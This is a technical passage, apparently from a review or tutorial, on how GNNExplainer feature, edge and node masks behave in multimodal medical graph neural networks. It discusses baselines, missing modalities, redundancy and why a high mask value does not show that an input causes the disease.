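Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Graph Convolutional Network of Multi-Modality Brain Imaging for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, built brain graphs for 755 people who were healthy or had mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. Each of the 90 brain regions is a node with three numbers, one each from structural MRI, a PET scan of glucose use and a PET scan of amyloid, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease. A feature mask shared by all nodes, as in the original GNNExplainer, would have only three values here, one per modality, so it couldn't show where in the brain each scan mattered. Showing that would take a separate value for every region and scan, or 270 in total.

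The paper uses Grad-CAM rather than masks. Grad-CAM combines the final layer's features according to how strongly they affect the score for a class. The network has already mixed the three scans by then, so each region gets a single score that doesn't separate the modalities. The same group also developed an approach that, according to Sadeghi and colleagues, learns one mask for the graph structure and another for the features. This line of work includes *Sparse Interpretation of Graph Convolutional Networks for Multi-modal Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and *Multi-Modal Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease using Interpretable Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2024).

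If each modality has its own branch, each branch can have its own masks. MOGONET has three branches, so it needs three feature masks and three edge masks. All six should preserve the final combined prediction. A mask that preserves only the methylation branch's output could explain that output well even if the last step of the model gives the branch almost no weight.

The Alzheimer's model *MVMGNN* (2026) has a separate feature mask for each of two views of the brain graph, with a value for every region and feature. Both views come from structural MRI, so the masks don't correspond to different modalities. They are also part of the model, so they aren't post-hoc explanations.

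### One mask per node type

In a heterogeneous graph, the natural way to divide features is by node type. DGL's *HeteroGNNExplainer* learns one feature mask for each node type and one edge mask for each edge type. But it has only one set of penalty weights, so an analyst who wants to penalize genes and clinical measurements differently has to change the code. According to the documentation, it sums the size penalty over edges and averages it over features, so the edge types with the most edges account for most of the edge penalty.

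The documentation includes an example with two node types, where the average feature mask value is 0.28 for games and 0.26 for users. The features in this example are random numbers, but using these averages as modality scores would still rank games first.

All nodes of one type share a feature mask, which is a problem when each gene is a node. *ClinGRAD*, by Hassan, Salem and colleagues, describes a 2025 dementia model with nodes for patients, genes and brain regions. Each of its 75 genes has a single feature, the gene's expression, so their shared mask would contain only one value and couldn't rank them. Each of the 32 brain regions has 107 imaging features, and their shared mask could rank those features but not the regions.

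Hassan and colleagues rank both genes and regions and list GNNExplainer among their methods, but they don't state which masks they learned. Ranking genes or regions would require an edge mask or a mask with one value per node.

### Node masks

Yan, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Prior knowledge-guided multilevel graph neural network for tumor risk prediction and interpretation*, modified GNNExplainer to mask nodes. Their model predicts whether a cancer patient will live longer than two or three years, depending on the cancer. A gene can have up to three nodes, one each for its expression, copy number (how many copies of the gene the tumour has) and methylation. Each node's mask value therefore applies to one modality of one gene. Yan and colleagues masked nodes rather than edges because the graph has few edges and varies little between patients.

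The method uses one penalty weight for all three modalities and fits the mask to the patient's true outcome instead of the model's prediction. In the loss printed in the paper, the cross-entropy and entropy terms also have the opposite signs from GNNExplainer's. With positive weights, minimizing this loss would lower the probability of the true outcome and push the mask values towards 0.5. Anyone reproducing the method should check the signs in the released code.

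Yan and colleagues convert the mask values to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value is from the mean, and average them over patients. In lower-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour, the highest score is 26.5 for a methylation node and 8.6 for a copy-number node. A z-score measures how far one gene stands out from the others, so a modality that contributes evenly through thousands of genes has no high scores. The gap therefore doesn't mean that methylation is three times as important. When the researchers trained the model on expression plus one other modality, adding copy number worked at least as well as adding methylation in all three cancers.

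A node mask can also be combined with a feature mask. Hazra and Ghosh (2025), in *Bridging Accuracy and Explainability in EEG-based Graph Attention Network for Depression Detection*, do this for a model that detects depression from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The nodes are 19 electrodes with 14 features each. The masked value of feature $j$ at electrode $i$ is

$$\tilde X_{ij} = \pi_{V,i}\,\pi_{F,j}\,X_{ij}$$

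where $\pi_V$ is the node mask and $\pi_F$ the feature mask. Edges, nodes and features each have their own weights for size and entropy, as the joint objective above has for each modality, although EEG is the only modality here.

This design needs only 33 values, one per electrode and one per feature, whereas a separate value for every electrode-feature pair would take 266. However, the two masks can't represent one feature mattering only at the front of the head and another only at the back. The masked input also depends only on the product of the two values. An electrode at 0.5 and a feature at 0.8 have the same effect as an electrode at 0.8 and a feature at 0.5, so the penalties determine how the product divides between them. Multiplying a modality gate by a feature mask creates the same ambiguity, but learning them in separate runs avoids it.

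### Masks shared across patients

In *BrainNNExplainer*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2021) learn a single edge mask for everyone in a dataset, which is possible because every brain graph has the same regions in the same order. They assume that people with the same disease have similar connection patterns, so a shared mask could reveal what is common to them and ignore individual noise.

Even a shared mask has many values that must be learned from few people. One of the two datasets covers 70 people, half of them with HIV, and has 90 brain regions, so there are 4,005 possible connections. Cui and colleagues train on 80% of the participants, so the mask could easily fit chance patterns in those 56 people.

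The method isn't purely post-hoc, because the loss includes the true diagnosis and the researchers retrain the model on the masked graphs after learning the mask. The mask therefore explains the model as it was before retraining. Accuracy rose from 74.29% to 77.14% for HIV and from 71.11% to 75.56% for bipolar disorder. Given the small test sets and five runs, these gains match one more correct prediction out of 35 for HIV and two more out of 45 for bipolar disorder.

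Patients and healthy participants share the same mask, so it can't represent a difference between them. Cui and colleagues compare a patient's masked graph with a healthy person's and find that the patient's has fewer connections within certain brain systems. The mask multiplies both graphs by the same numbers, so that difference comes from the two people's scans.

GNN-SubNet, which Pfeifer and colleagues published in 2022, extends shared explanations to multimodal data. It represents every patient with the same network of interacting proteins, using gene expression and DNA methylation as node features. A modified GNNExplainer produces one explanation for the whole model, which the researchers use to find groups of connected proteins involved in a disease. However, a score for a whole protein doesn't show whether its expression or its methylation mattered.

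In *A Self-guided Multimodal Approach to Enhancing Graph Representation Learning for Alzheimer's Diseases*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024) combine a person's brain graph with the titles and abstracts of 20,108 research papers on Alzheimer's disease. Their model condenses the brain graph into one node and connects that node to every abstract. A data mask scales the connections between brain regions, and a knowledge mask scales the edges to the abstracts. They learn one pair of masks for men and another for women. Both masks in each pair are edge masks, and the second modality is published text rather than data about the patient.

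Wang and colleagues learn the two masks jointly and divide each penalty by the number of entries in the mask. In the dataset with 85 brain regions, the data mask has 7,225 entries, so the penalty for keeping an abstract is a little over a third of the penalty for keeping a brain connection entry. They also use Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the masks during learning. With suitable settings, most edges are almost fully present or absent in each run of the model, which helps it avoid relying on half-strength edges.

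The loss again includes the true diagnosis, and the underlying model is weak. In the larger dataset, 81% of participants are healthy controls, so always predicting "healthy" would be 81% accurate. None of the versions that use all the abstracts reaches that accuracy, so even a mask that describes the model faithfully could reveal little about Alzheimer's disease.

The designs differ in what a single mask value covers:

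| Design | One mask value covers | What it can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| one mask over joined features | one feature at every node | the nodes where the feature matters |
| one mask per branch | one feature at every node in that branch | the nodes where the feature matters |
| one mask per node type | one feature at every node of that type | individual genes, if each gene is a node |
| node mask | all the features of one node | the features within the node |
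| mask shared across patients | one edge, node or feature in every patient | individual patients |

### Masking raw inputs or learned embeddings

A mask on the raw inputs scores features a clinician can recognize, such as hippocampal volume, but some inputs can't be scaled meaningfully. In *A comparative analysis of graph neural networks and classical machine learning*, Shaik and Sarmadi (2026) trained a GNN to predict whether the bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii* resists carbapenems, a group of last-line antibiotics. Each genome is a graph of about 1,720 genes on average, with edges between neighbouring genes. Each gene enters the model as an identification number, so scaling the number changes which gene it refers to. For example, multiplying gene number 4,000 by 0.5 gives 2,000, the number of a different gene.

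Shaik and Sarmadi therefore masked the 128-number embedding that the model learns for each gene. They ran GNNExplainer for 200 steps per genome and took the 20 genes with the highest scores. Each embedding belongs to one gene, so the scores can still be interpreted.

The choice of baseline is less clear. An embedding of all zeros may never have appeared in training, and it doesn't represent the absence of a gene. If the bacterium lacked the gene, the graph would have no node for it, and the genes on either side would be neighbours. The average embedding of all genes may be a better baseline, since it at least resembles the model's usual inputs.

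Embeddings are also convenient for scans, but if an encoder turns an MRI scan into 256 numbers, a mask on those numbers can show that the scan mattered but not which part of the brain did. The mask has to be applied before the modalities are merged.

Modalities may also enter at different layers. *Integrated Brain Connectivity Analysis with fMRI, DTI, and sMRI* (2024) describes a model that adds structural MRI measurements to the node features only after the first layer. A mask on the initial features would not cover these measurements, so the explanation would omit structural MRI however much the model relied on it. The analyst has to mask each modality at the layer where it enters.

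### Baseline values and missing modalities

Common software replaces a masked feature with zero, but what zero means depends on the kind of data.

| Data | Meaning of zero | Possible baseline |
|---|---|---|
| standardized measurement | the average | a value from another patient |
| volume of a brain region | the region is absent | the average for people of similar age and sex |
| gene expression, not standardized | the gene is inactive | a value from another patient |
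| methylation as a fraction | the site has no methylation | the average for that site |
| copy number as a change from normal | the normal number of copies | zero |
| category coded in 0s and 1s | no category, or the reference category | another patient's complete set of codes |

A poor choice of baseline can distort the comparison between modalities. Suppose a model uses copy number as a change from normal and methylation as a fraction, and the explainer multiplies each by its mask. Masking out a copy-number value then returns the gene to normal, while masking out a methylation value of 0.9 changes it to 0, an extreme value. The methylation mask may stay high only because its baseline is unusual.

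Drawing each baseline value separately can also create unrealistic patients. If two genes nearly always rise and fall together, independent draws may make one high and the other low. Taking all of a modality's values from one other patient preserves such correlations within the baseline, although a partly masked patient still combines values from two people.

A missing modality raises a different problem. Suppose a patient never had a PET scan, and the developers filled in the missing features with their average values. If the baseline is also the average, then $X - Z = 0$ and the PET mask has no effect on the prediction. The size penalty then pushes the mask values towards zero, so PET appears unimportant when it was never measured.

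Missing modalities can distort mask values averaged over patients. For example, if PET has a mean mask value of 0.8 in the 60% of patients who had the scan and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.48. A clinical score with a mask value of 0.6 in every patient would rank above it. The analyst should average only over patients who have the modality and report how many there are.

If the baseline comes from another patient instead, masking out the missing PET scan replaces the filled-in values with that patient's real ones. A high mask value then means that the prediction depends on the filled-in values, not on anything in a scan. Some models also have an input that records whether a modality is missing. This input can be informative, for example if doctors order PET mostly for patients they are worried about, so it needs its own mask value to separate its effect from the scan's.

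### Learning the masks jointly or separately

Masks learned jointly can contradict masks learned one at a time. Suppose a scan and a gene panel each add 2.0 to the logit, each has a gate that is either 0 or 1, and keeping either one adds a penalty of 0.2.

With joint learning, the total loss is 0.42 if the explainer keeps both modalities, 0.33 if it keeps one and 0.69 if it keeps neither. So the explainer keeps one, and the choice of which is arbitrary.

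If the analyst instead learns one gate at a time while the other modality stays intact, each modality looks expendable. Dropping the scan raises the cross-entropy from 0.02 to 0.13, an increase smaller than the 0.2 reduction in the loss from closing the gate, and the same is true of the genes. Both gates therefore close, and applying them together reduces the probability to 0.5. If the analyst masks out the other modality during each run, both gates stay open.

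The three procedures keep one modality, neither modality and both modalities, respectively. Only joint learning tests the masks in combination, so it is the natural choice for finding a set of inputs that preserves the prediction. Separate runs can still show what a modality adds when the others are present or what it can do alone. The analyst should apply the separately learned masks together and rerun the model before presenting them as one explanation.

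### Turning mask values into a modality score

Readers often want one number per modality, but the sum, mean and maximum of the mask values give very different results. In the example with a thousand genes, suppose the explainer keeps every gene and the one useful clinical feature.

| Summary of the mask values | Genes | Clinical features |
|---|---|---|
| sum | 1,000 | 1 |
| mean | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| maximum | 1 | 1 |
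| actual contribution to the logit | 2.0 | 1.0 |

None of the summaries reproduces the two-to-one ratio, because a mask value of 1 means that a feature was kept, not how much it contributed. The sum favours modalities with many features. Adding irrelevant features lowers the mean, so 90 more useless clinical measurements would reduce it from 0.1 to 0.01. The maximum reflects only the feature with the highest mask value.

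Stopping the optimization early makes the sum even less reliable. With a penalty of 0.005 per entry, the best mask drops every gene, but 100 default steps only lower the genes' mask values from 0.5 to about 0.27. Their sum is then about 269, compared with about 3 for the clinical features, so the summed score would attribute nearly all the importance to the genes.

Recent models also use attention weights for this purpose. *Federated Transformer-GNN for Privacy-Preserving Brain Tumor Localization with Modality-Level Explainability* (2026) scores each type of MRI by averaging the attention on its image patches, so that a type doesn't score higher just because it has more patches. These scores measure the model's attention, but not how the prediction would change without that type of scan.

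Using one gate per modality avoids having to summarize thousands of mask values. Replacing a whole modality with its baseline is even more direct. In the example, replacing the genes lowers the logit by 2.0, and replacing the clinical features lowers it by 1.0.

### Modalities that act through the edges

A modality can matter even when its feature mask is near zero, because researchers may have used it to build the edges. Write the model's output as $f(A(X), X)$, where the features $X$ enter both directly and through the adjacency matrix $A(X)$. The effect of a small change in the features is

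$$\frac{df}{dX} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial A}\frac{\partial A}{\partial X}$$

A feature mask normally acts after the graph is built, so it captures only the first term and misses the second, which is the effect through the edges.

The Alzheimer's brain graphs of Zhou and colleagues have this structure. Each region connects to the ten regions most similar to it in the three scans, and the weight of an edge is

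$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|v_i-v_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the measurements in the two regions and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose two regions have the same MRI and glucose values but differ by 2 in amyloid, and $\sigma = 1$. The edge weight is 0.14, and without the amyloid difference it would be 1. Setting the amyloid feature mask to zero after building the graph leaves the weight at 0.14, so amyloid still affects how much information the two regions exchange.

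In population graphs, a modality may help determine the links between patients instead of being a node feature. *Graph-Based Deep Learning for Medical Diagnosis and Analysis* describes such a graph, which Parisot and colleagues used to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease. Accuracy improved when they added APOE4, a genetic risk factor, to the rule for linking patients and removed age from it.

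The effect on a single prediction can be large. Suppose a patient's own scan adds 0.2 to the logit, and four neighbours of similar age together add 1.6. If the patient were 20 years younger, the graph would contain different neighbours, who might add −0.4 instead. Age would then change the logit by 2.0 even though it has no feature mask value. The edge mask would show that the four neighbours matter, but not that they are neighbours because of age.

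Diffusion imaging, which traces nerve fibres, plays a similar role in *ClinGRAD*, where it contributes only to the weights of edges between brain regions. Hassan and colleagues report that adding it raised accuracy from 92.05% to 93.15% in distinguishing four diagnoses. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the standard deviation was about 3.6 points across three folds of cross-validation.

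Even a high edge mask value would not be clear evidence that the prediction relied on diffusion imaging, because a small network computes each edge weight from both the imaging and the physical distance between regions. The connection maps also come from groups of other people, so they contain no information specific to the patient's own nerve fibres.

To measure how a modality affects the prediction through the edges, the analyst can rebuild the edges without that modality and run the trained model on the new graph. Removing the modality from the node features at the same time would mix this effect with the effect of the features. If the analyst removes only the features, the old edges may connect nodes that are no longer similar, as Sadeghi and colleagues point out.

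The analyst can separate the two effects by changing one part at a time. Replacing the amyloid features while keeping the original edges measures the direct effect. Keeping the features and rebuilding the edges without amyloid measures the effect through the graph. The second test is poorly suited to gradient descent, because each region is either among the ten most similar or not, but the test needs only one extra run of the model per patient.

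## What a mask value means

Suppose GNNExplainer gives hippocampal volume a mask value of 0.9 and a gene a mask value of 0.1 for the patient whose predicted probability is 0.85. When the optimization stopped, the model's input for hippocampal volume was a blend of 90% of the patient's real value and 10% of the baseline value, and its input for the gene was 10% real and 90% baseline.

If the optimization converged, the 0.9 indicates only that, for this patient, target class, baseline and penalty, keeping hippocampal volume close to its real value helped the model give the target class a high probability. The 0.1 means that the explainer could replace most of the gene's value without raising the cross-entropy by more than it lowered the penalties.

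Neither number is a probability. In the derivation by Ying and colleagues, a mask value is the expected presence of an edge in a random explanation graph, but the explainer fits that graph's distribution to minimize the loss. A value of 0.9 would mean a 90% chance that the edge matters only if about nine in ten edges with that value mattered, and the loss doesn't enforce this.

Mask values aren't shares of the prediction, because they have no fixed total. Integrated Gradients, by contrast, adds up gradients as the edges go from absent to fully present. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) explains that the resulting edge scores sum to the difference in output between the intact graph and the fully masked one.

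Di Mauro and colleagues also point out that PyG's edge mask scales the message but leaves the edge in place. The patient from the first section had a value of 0.2, two neighbours at 0.8 and 0.6, and a new value of 0.45. A mask value of 0 on the edge from the neighbour at 0.8 turns that message into 0, so the mean is 0.3 and the patient's new value is 0.25. Deleting the edge leaves only the neighbour at 0.6, so the mean is 0.6 and the new value is 0.4. A mask value therefore describes the effect of blocking a message, which can differ from the effect of never linking the two patients. The two effects are the same in networks that sum messages with fixed weights, but can differ in graph convolutional networks and in networks with attention.

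Intermediate values are also a problem because an edge at 0.9 is an unfamiliar input to a model trained only on edges that were either present or absent, as *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out. This should affect models trained on graphs with similarity weights less, since their training data already includes fractional edges.

### Which evidence the masks keep

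He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, worked out which edges GNNExplainer should keep in a very simple model. The model has one linear layer that sums the neighbours' messages, has no bias term and chooses between two classes. Its logit for patient $v$ is a sum with one term per neighbour:

$$z_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x_u}\cdot x_u$$

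Here $x_u$ holds the features of neighbour $u$, and the derivative measures how strongly the logit responds to them. Suppose $z_v$ is positive, so the model predicts the positive class. The first proposition is that mutual information is highest when the explanation contains exactly the neighbours for which

$$\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x_u}\cdot x_u > 0$$

The proposition holds because the loss falls whenever the logit rises, and the logit is highest when the mask keeps every positive term and drops every negative one, however large or small each term is. The proposition leaves out the size penalty, which can also remove weak supporting evidence, as in the earlier example with three neighbours.

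The table is for a patient with four neighbours and a size penalty of 0.005 per edge. The logit is 0.9, a probability of 0.71.

| Neighbour | Contribution to the logit | Best mask for the predicted class | Best mask for the other class | First mask minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | +0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Neighbours A and B both have a mask value of 1, although A contributes five times as much as B. C and D both have a mask value of 0, although C has no effect and D counts strongly against the prediction. The model gives a probability of 0.92 on the masked graph, well above the original 0.71, because the mask has removed the opposing evidence.

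Real networks have several layers and nonlinear functions, so an edge's effect can depend on its own strength and on the other edges. The second proposition covers such networks, one edge at a time. Let $\omega_{ij}$ be the mask value of the edge between $i$ and $j$. The edge gradient, $\partial z_v/\partial \omega_{ij}$, is the change in the logit per unit of mask value. If it is positive for every $\omega_{ij}$ from 0 to 1, the logit always rises as the edge gets stronger, so the best mask value is 1. If it is negative throughout, the logit always falls, so the best value is 0.

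The result assumes two classes and holds the other edges fixed, whereas GNNExplainer changes all of them at once. He and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss dependencies between edges. They deal with the size penalty separately. With a penalty weight of $\alpha$, the sign that has to stay constant is that of

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \omega_{ij}}\left[-\log P_\Phi(y)\right] + \alpha$$

An edge's mask value moves towards 1 if, throughout its range, increasing it lowers the cross-entropy faster than it raises the size penalty. The edge stays only if this holds. Under the same condition, the entropy penalty only speeds up the movement towards 0 or 1.

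### How often the condition held

He and colleagues first tested a one-layer linear network that predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. Each graph had 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 blue and the rest grey. They compared GNNExplainer's mask with a simpler one that gives 1 to every edge with a gradient above 0.001 and 0 to the others. The average cosine similarity between the two masks was 0.998, where 1 means the scores are proportional. They used a learning rate of 0.5 to make sure the optimization converged, so a run with default settings may not match the theory as closely.

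The similarity between GNNExplainer and the signs of the gradients was lower, at 0.85, in a four-layer network that predicts how many steps a node is from the nearest infected node.

The researchers then checked the constant-sign condition directly. They trained three common types of GNN, with one to five layers, on five datasets for node prediction and three for graph prediction. For each edge, they lowered the mask value from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recorded whether the gradient changed sign. It did for only a small percentage of edges in node prediction, slightly more in the more nonlinear networks, and for almost all edges in graph prediction.

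GNNExplainer's masks could still resemble the gradient signs when the condition failed. He and colleagues suggest that the penalties, which favour small masks with values near 0 or 1, may lead the explainer to keep edges whose gradient is positive at full strength. This explanation is plausible, but the propositions don't prove it.

For medical models, the difference between the two tasks matters more than the average result. The condition usually held in the task that resembles labeling patients in a population graph, but usually failed in the one that resembles classifying whole brain graphs. In a brain graph model, a connection might therefore support the diagnosis at half strength and oppose it at full strength. The analyst can check this by computing the gradient at both strengths.

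None of the eight datasets contained patient data, and some of the networks had learned little. On the three datasets of linked web pages, accuracy was usually below 50%, and three of the graph prediction models did no better than chance. The sign counts for those models may not hold for a good clinical model.

### Telling opposing evidence from irrelevant evidence

*Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) also notes that GNNExplainer's scores don't show the direction of an effect, and attributes this to mutual information, which can't be negative. The more direct reason is that the sigmoid keeps every mask value between 0 and 1. Opposing evidence can't have a negative value, so it ends up near 0 with the irrelevant evidence.

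Edges that oppose the prediction and edges that are irrelevant to it get low mask values for different reasons. The cross-entropy term lowers the value of an opposing edge. Its gradient for an irrelevant edge is near zero, so only the size penalty moves that edge's value down from its starting point of about 0.5. After a short run with a weak penalty, an irrelevant edge may therefore have a higher value than an opposing one and look more important.

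As a remedy, He and colleagues propose running the explainer again with the other class as the target. Evidence against the original prediction is evidence for the other class, so the second mask keeps it. For the patient with a 0.85 probability of progression, the second run looks for inputs that favour "no progression", such as a good result on one of the memory tests. In PyG, the analyst can do this by choosing the "phenomenon" option and supplying the other class as the target.

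| Value for the predicted class | Value for the other class | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | supports the prediction |
| low | high | opposes the prediction |
| low | low | irrelevant, too weak to justify the penalty, or redundant |
| high | high | the effect depends on the other inputs, or the optimization hasn't converged |

In the red and blue task, the first mask minus the second had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the raw gradients. That task is unusually favourable because all red neighbours count about equally, as do all blue ones. When contributions differ in size, the subtraction recovers their signs but not their sizes. For the four neighbours in the table above, the similarity is 0.89, and A and B still have the same score.

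With three or more possible diagnoses, there is no single opposite class, so the analyst needs one run for each alternative. An input can support one alternative and have no effect on another.

### When two modalities carry the same information

Suppose a model uses a scan measure and a blood marker, with mask values $m_1$ and $m_2$, and its logit is

$$z = 6\cdot\min(1,\, m_1 + m_2) - 3$$

The logit is −3 (a probability of 0.05) when both are masked out and 3 (a probability of 0.95) when one or both are kept. The table uses a size penalty of 0.1 per unit of mask value and no entropy penalty.

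| Scan, $m_1$ | Blood marker, $m_2$ | Probability | Cross-entropy | Size penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.00 | 3.05 |

Without the entropy penalty, every mask whose two values add up to 1 is equally good. A result of 0.9 for the scan and 0.1 for the blood marker has the same loss as the reverse, because the formula treats the two inputs identically. The entropy penalty is lowest for masks that keep one input and drop the other, whichever input is kept. The random starting mask can therefore determine which modality the explanation names, which is one source of variation between runs.

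A low mask value for the blood marker doesn't show that the model ignored it. Changing the target class doesn't show whether the model used it either, because neither input favours the other class, so the marker's mask value is low in both runs. The gradient is also uninformative, since it is zero for each input when both are intact. Replacing either input alone leaves the probability at 0.95. Only replacing both reveals that the prediction depends on them.

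*Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025) calls an element relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation, and necessary if it belongs to all of them. The scan and the blood marker are both relevant, but neither is necessary. A single mask can't show whether an element is necessary or only relevant, because it presents only one explanation. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) notes the same limit in many other explainers, and adds that a feature can be redundant for one prediction but still informative for the model in general.

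*Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) applies the idea to diagnosis. Its explanations are minimal sets of a patient's features that guarantee the same decision whatever the values of the other features. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) points out that one case can have several such sets of different sizes. A GNNExplainer mask offers a weaker assurance because it tests only the baseline values the analyst chose.

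To test whether a model relies on a critical symptom, Sonna and Grastien search for an explanation that leaves the symptom out. If they find one, the model can reach the diagnosis without that symptom. The same test works with masks. The analyst holds the scan at its baseline, learns a mask for everything else, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Here it does, because the blood marker is enough to support it. Repeating the test with the blood marker held at its baseline shows that the scan is also enough.

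### When the signal is spread over many inputs

An explanation can also leave out most of the features a prediction depends on. Suppose each of 200 genes adds 0.05 to a patient's logit, for a total of 10 and a probability above 0.999. With a size penalty of 0.005 per gene, the best selection contains only 44 genes. They bring the probability to 0.90, and adding another gene would lower the cross-entropy by slightly less than its penalty.

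The explanation omits the other 156 genes, which supply 78% of the original logit. Any other 44 genes would have worked equally well, so a biologist looking for a shared function among the selected genes would be studying an arbitrary sample. Without the entropy penalty, a mask that gives every gene a value of 0.22 is just as good. A reader could easily conclude from that mask that no gene mattered, even though the genes together determined the prediction.

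*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* gives the extreme example of a classifier that labels a graph positive if it has at least one edge. In a graph with 50 edges, any single edge is a sufficient explanation, but removing that edge doesn't change the label. Removing an explanation changes the label only if the explanation contains all 50 edges.

Many biological systems have this kind of redundancy. Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim (2026), in *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, argue that most biomedical predictions have no single correct explanatory subgraph, because several overlapping mechanisms may fit what is known. So a small subgraph that preserves the prediction is one of several possible explanations, and its size isn't evidence that the biology is simple.

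### What averages over patients can hide

Studies often average mask values across patients to rank features for a disease, which can hide a feature's high values in a small subgroup. For example, a rare mutation with a mask value of 0.9 in 10 patients and 0.1 in the other 90 has an average of only 0.18.

An average of 0.5 is even harder to interpret. Suppose the mask values for the scan and the blood marker both average 0.5 over 100 patients. The model may rely on the scan in half of the patients and on the blood marker in the rest. Or the two may be redundant in every patient, as in the example above, and the explainer may have picked one at random each time. Plotting the individual values wouldn't distinguish these cases, because both produce values near 0 and near 1.

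Replacing the modality that each patient's mask selected would help distinguish real subgroups from redundant modalities. The predictions would change if the subgroups are real, but not if the modalities are redundant, because the model would still have the other modality. Allemailem and colleagues recommend reporting the spread along with any average, which would at least show that patients differ.

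Collecting more explanations may not help either. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* compares the classifier that checks for at least one edge with another that checks whether every node has an edge. Whenever the two agree on a label, their smallest label-preserving subgraphs are identical, so combining the explanations of any number of such graphs can't reveal which classifier produced them. This result depends on dropping the unselected nodes, and an edge mask that keeps every node could distinguish the classifiers. The example still shows that different models can have the same minimal explanations.

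### From prediction to cause

A feature can have a high mask value without being associated with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) discusses suppressor variables, which improve a prediction only by removing irrelevant variation from another input. In one example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may still need age to interpret the measurement.

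To see how this affects a mask, suppose normal blood pressure is 90 plus half the person's age. The disease raises blood pressure above that level and is equally common at every age. The model predicts the disease from the excess, and the baseline for age is the average, 55.

| Patient | Blood pressure | Excess with the real age | Excess with age 55 | Effect of masking age out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
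| 30 years old | 125 | 20 | 7.5 | the probability of disease falls |
| 80 years old | 150 | 20 | 32.5 | the probability of disease rises |

The explainer's objective favors keeping age for the younger patient and dropping it for the older one, even though the model treats both alike and age doesn't affect the risk of disease. A high mask value for age correctly describes the model, which does use age, but it would mislead a reader who took it as evidence that age is a risk factor.

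Haufe and colleagues list many methods that assign importance to suppressors, including gradients and Shapley values. GNNExplainer isn't on their list, but the example shows that its masks can do the same. *cc-Shapley* (2026) connects the problem to collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others influence, as age and the disease influence blood pressure here. Among people with the same blood pressure, the younger ones are more likely to be ill, so age becomes informative once blood pressure is also an input.

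The example also shows how masking differs from a change in the real world. The mask changes the patient's recorded age but not the blood pressure. If the patient actually grew older, normal blood pressure would rise too, and the prediction would stay the same. *From Signals to Causes* (2026) argues that clinicians need to know, for example, whether the prediction would differ if a patient had never smoked. Masking the smoking record can't answer that, because the lung measurements would still be those of a smoker.

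A high mask value doesn't identify a treatment target, because many of the best predictors are consequences of a disease. For example, a low memory score may dominate the explanation for a patient with a high predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease. If the patient practises the test and scores better, the predicted probability may fall, but the disease continues. Haufe and colleagues similarly note that treating a symptom can change the model's output without affecting the condition that causes it.

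Even when a model is confident and usually right, a high mask value doesn't show that an input causes the disease. Suppose a hospital uses one scanner only for patients whom specialists already suspect of having Alzheimer's disease. A model could learn to recognize that scanner's images, predict the disease with a probability of 0.99 and usually be right. A high mask value for the scanner would be correct, but using another scanner wouldn't protect anyone from the disease. Deleting the input and seeing the probability collapse wouldn't establish a cause either. Di Mauro and colleagues note that a large effect of this kind shows that the output is sensitive to the change, not that the input has a causal effect in the process that generated the data.

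*Feature salience* (2026) argues that goals such as finding causes require knowledge of how the data arose, which current attribution methods can't supply. Allemailem and colleagues therefore separate the kinds of evidence behind a biological claim. One kind is an explanation derived from a model, such as a mask. Another is agreement with a database of known interactions, which still doesn't confirm a mechanism. Such databases also contain more links for heavily studied genes, so a model can learn which genes researchers have studied most. Other evidence comes from experiments on molecules, cells and animals, and from observational studies and clinical trials in people.

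The right experiment depends on the claim being tested. If the mask highlights a gene, researchers can alter that gene in cells and measure whether the proposed pathway responds. If they then develop a drug, a binding experiment can show that the drug binds to its target protein, but not that patients benefit from it.

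## Checking whether the explanation repeats

If a scan and a blood marker carry the same information, GNNExplainer may select the scan in one run and the blood marker in the next, even for the same patient and model. An explanation can also change because the analyst chose a different penalty, the patient's data shifted slightly, or the developers retrained the model. To tell these causes apart, the analyst should vary one thing at a time.

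| Source of variation | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| explainer restarts | the random starting mask | the model, the patient and every explainer setting |
| explainer settings | one setting, such as the penalty weight | the model, the patient and the starting mask |
| the patient's data or graph | one small, realistic change | the model, the settings and the starting mask |
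| retraining | the random seed for training | the training data, the patient and the settings |

Restarts come first because they show how much the explanation varies by chance. A difference between the explanations from two penalties or two models means little unless it is larger than the difference between two restarts.

### Measuring how much two explanations differ

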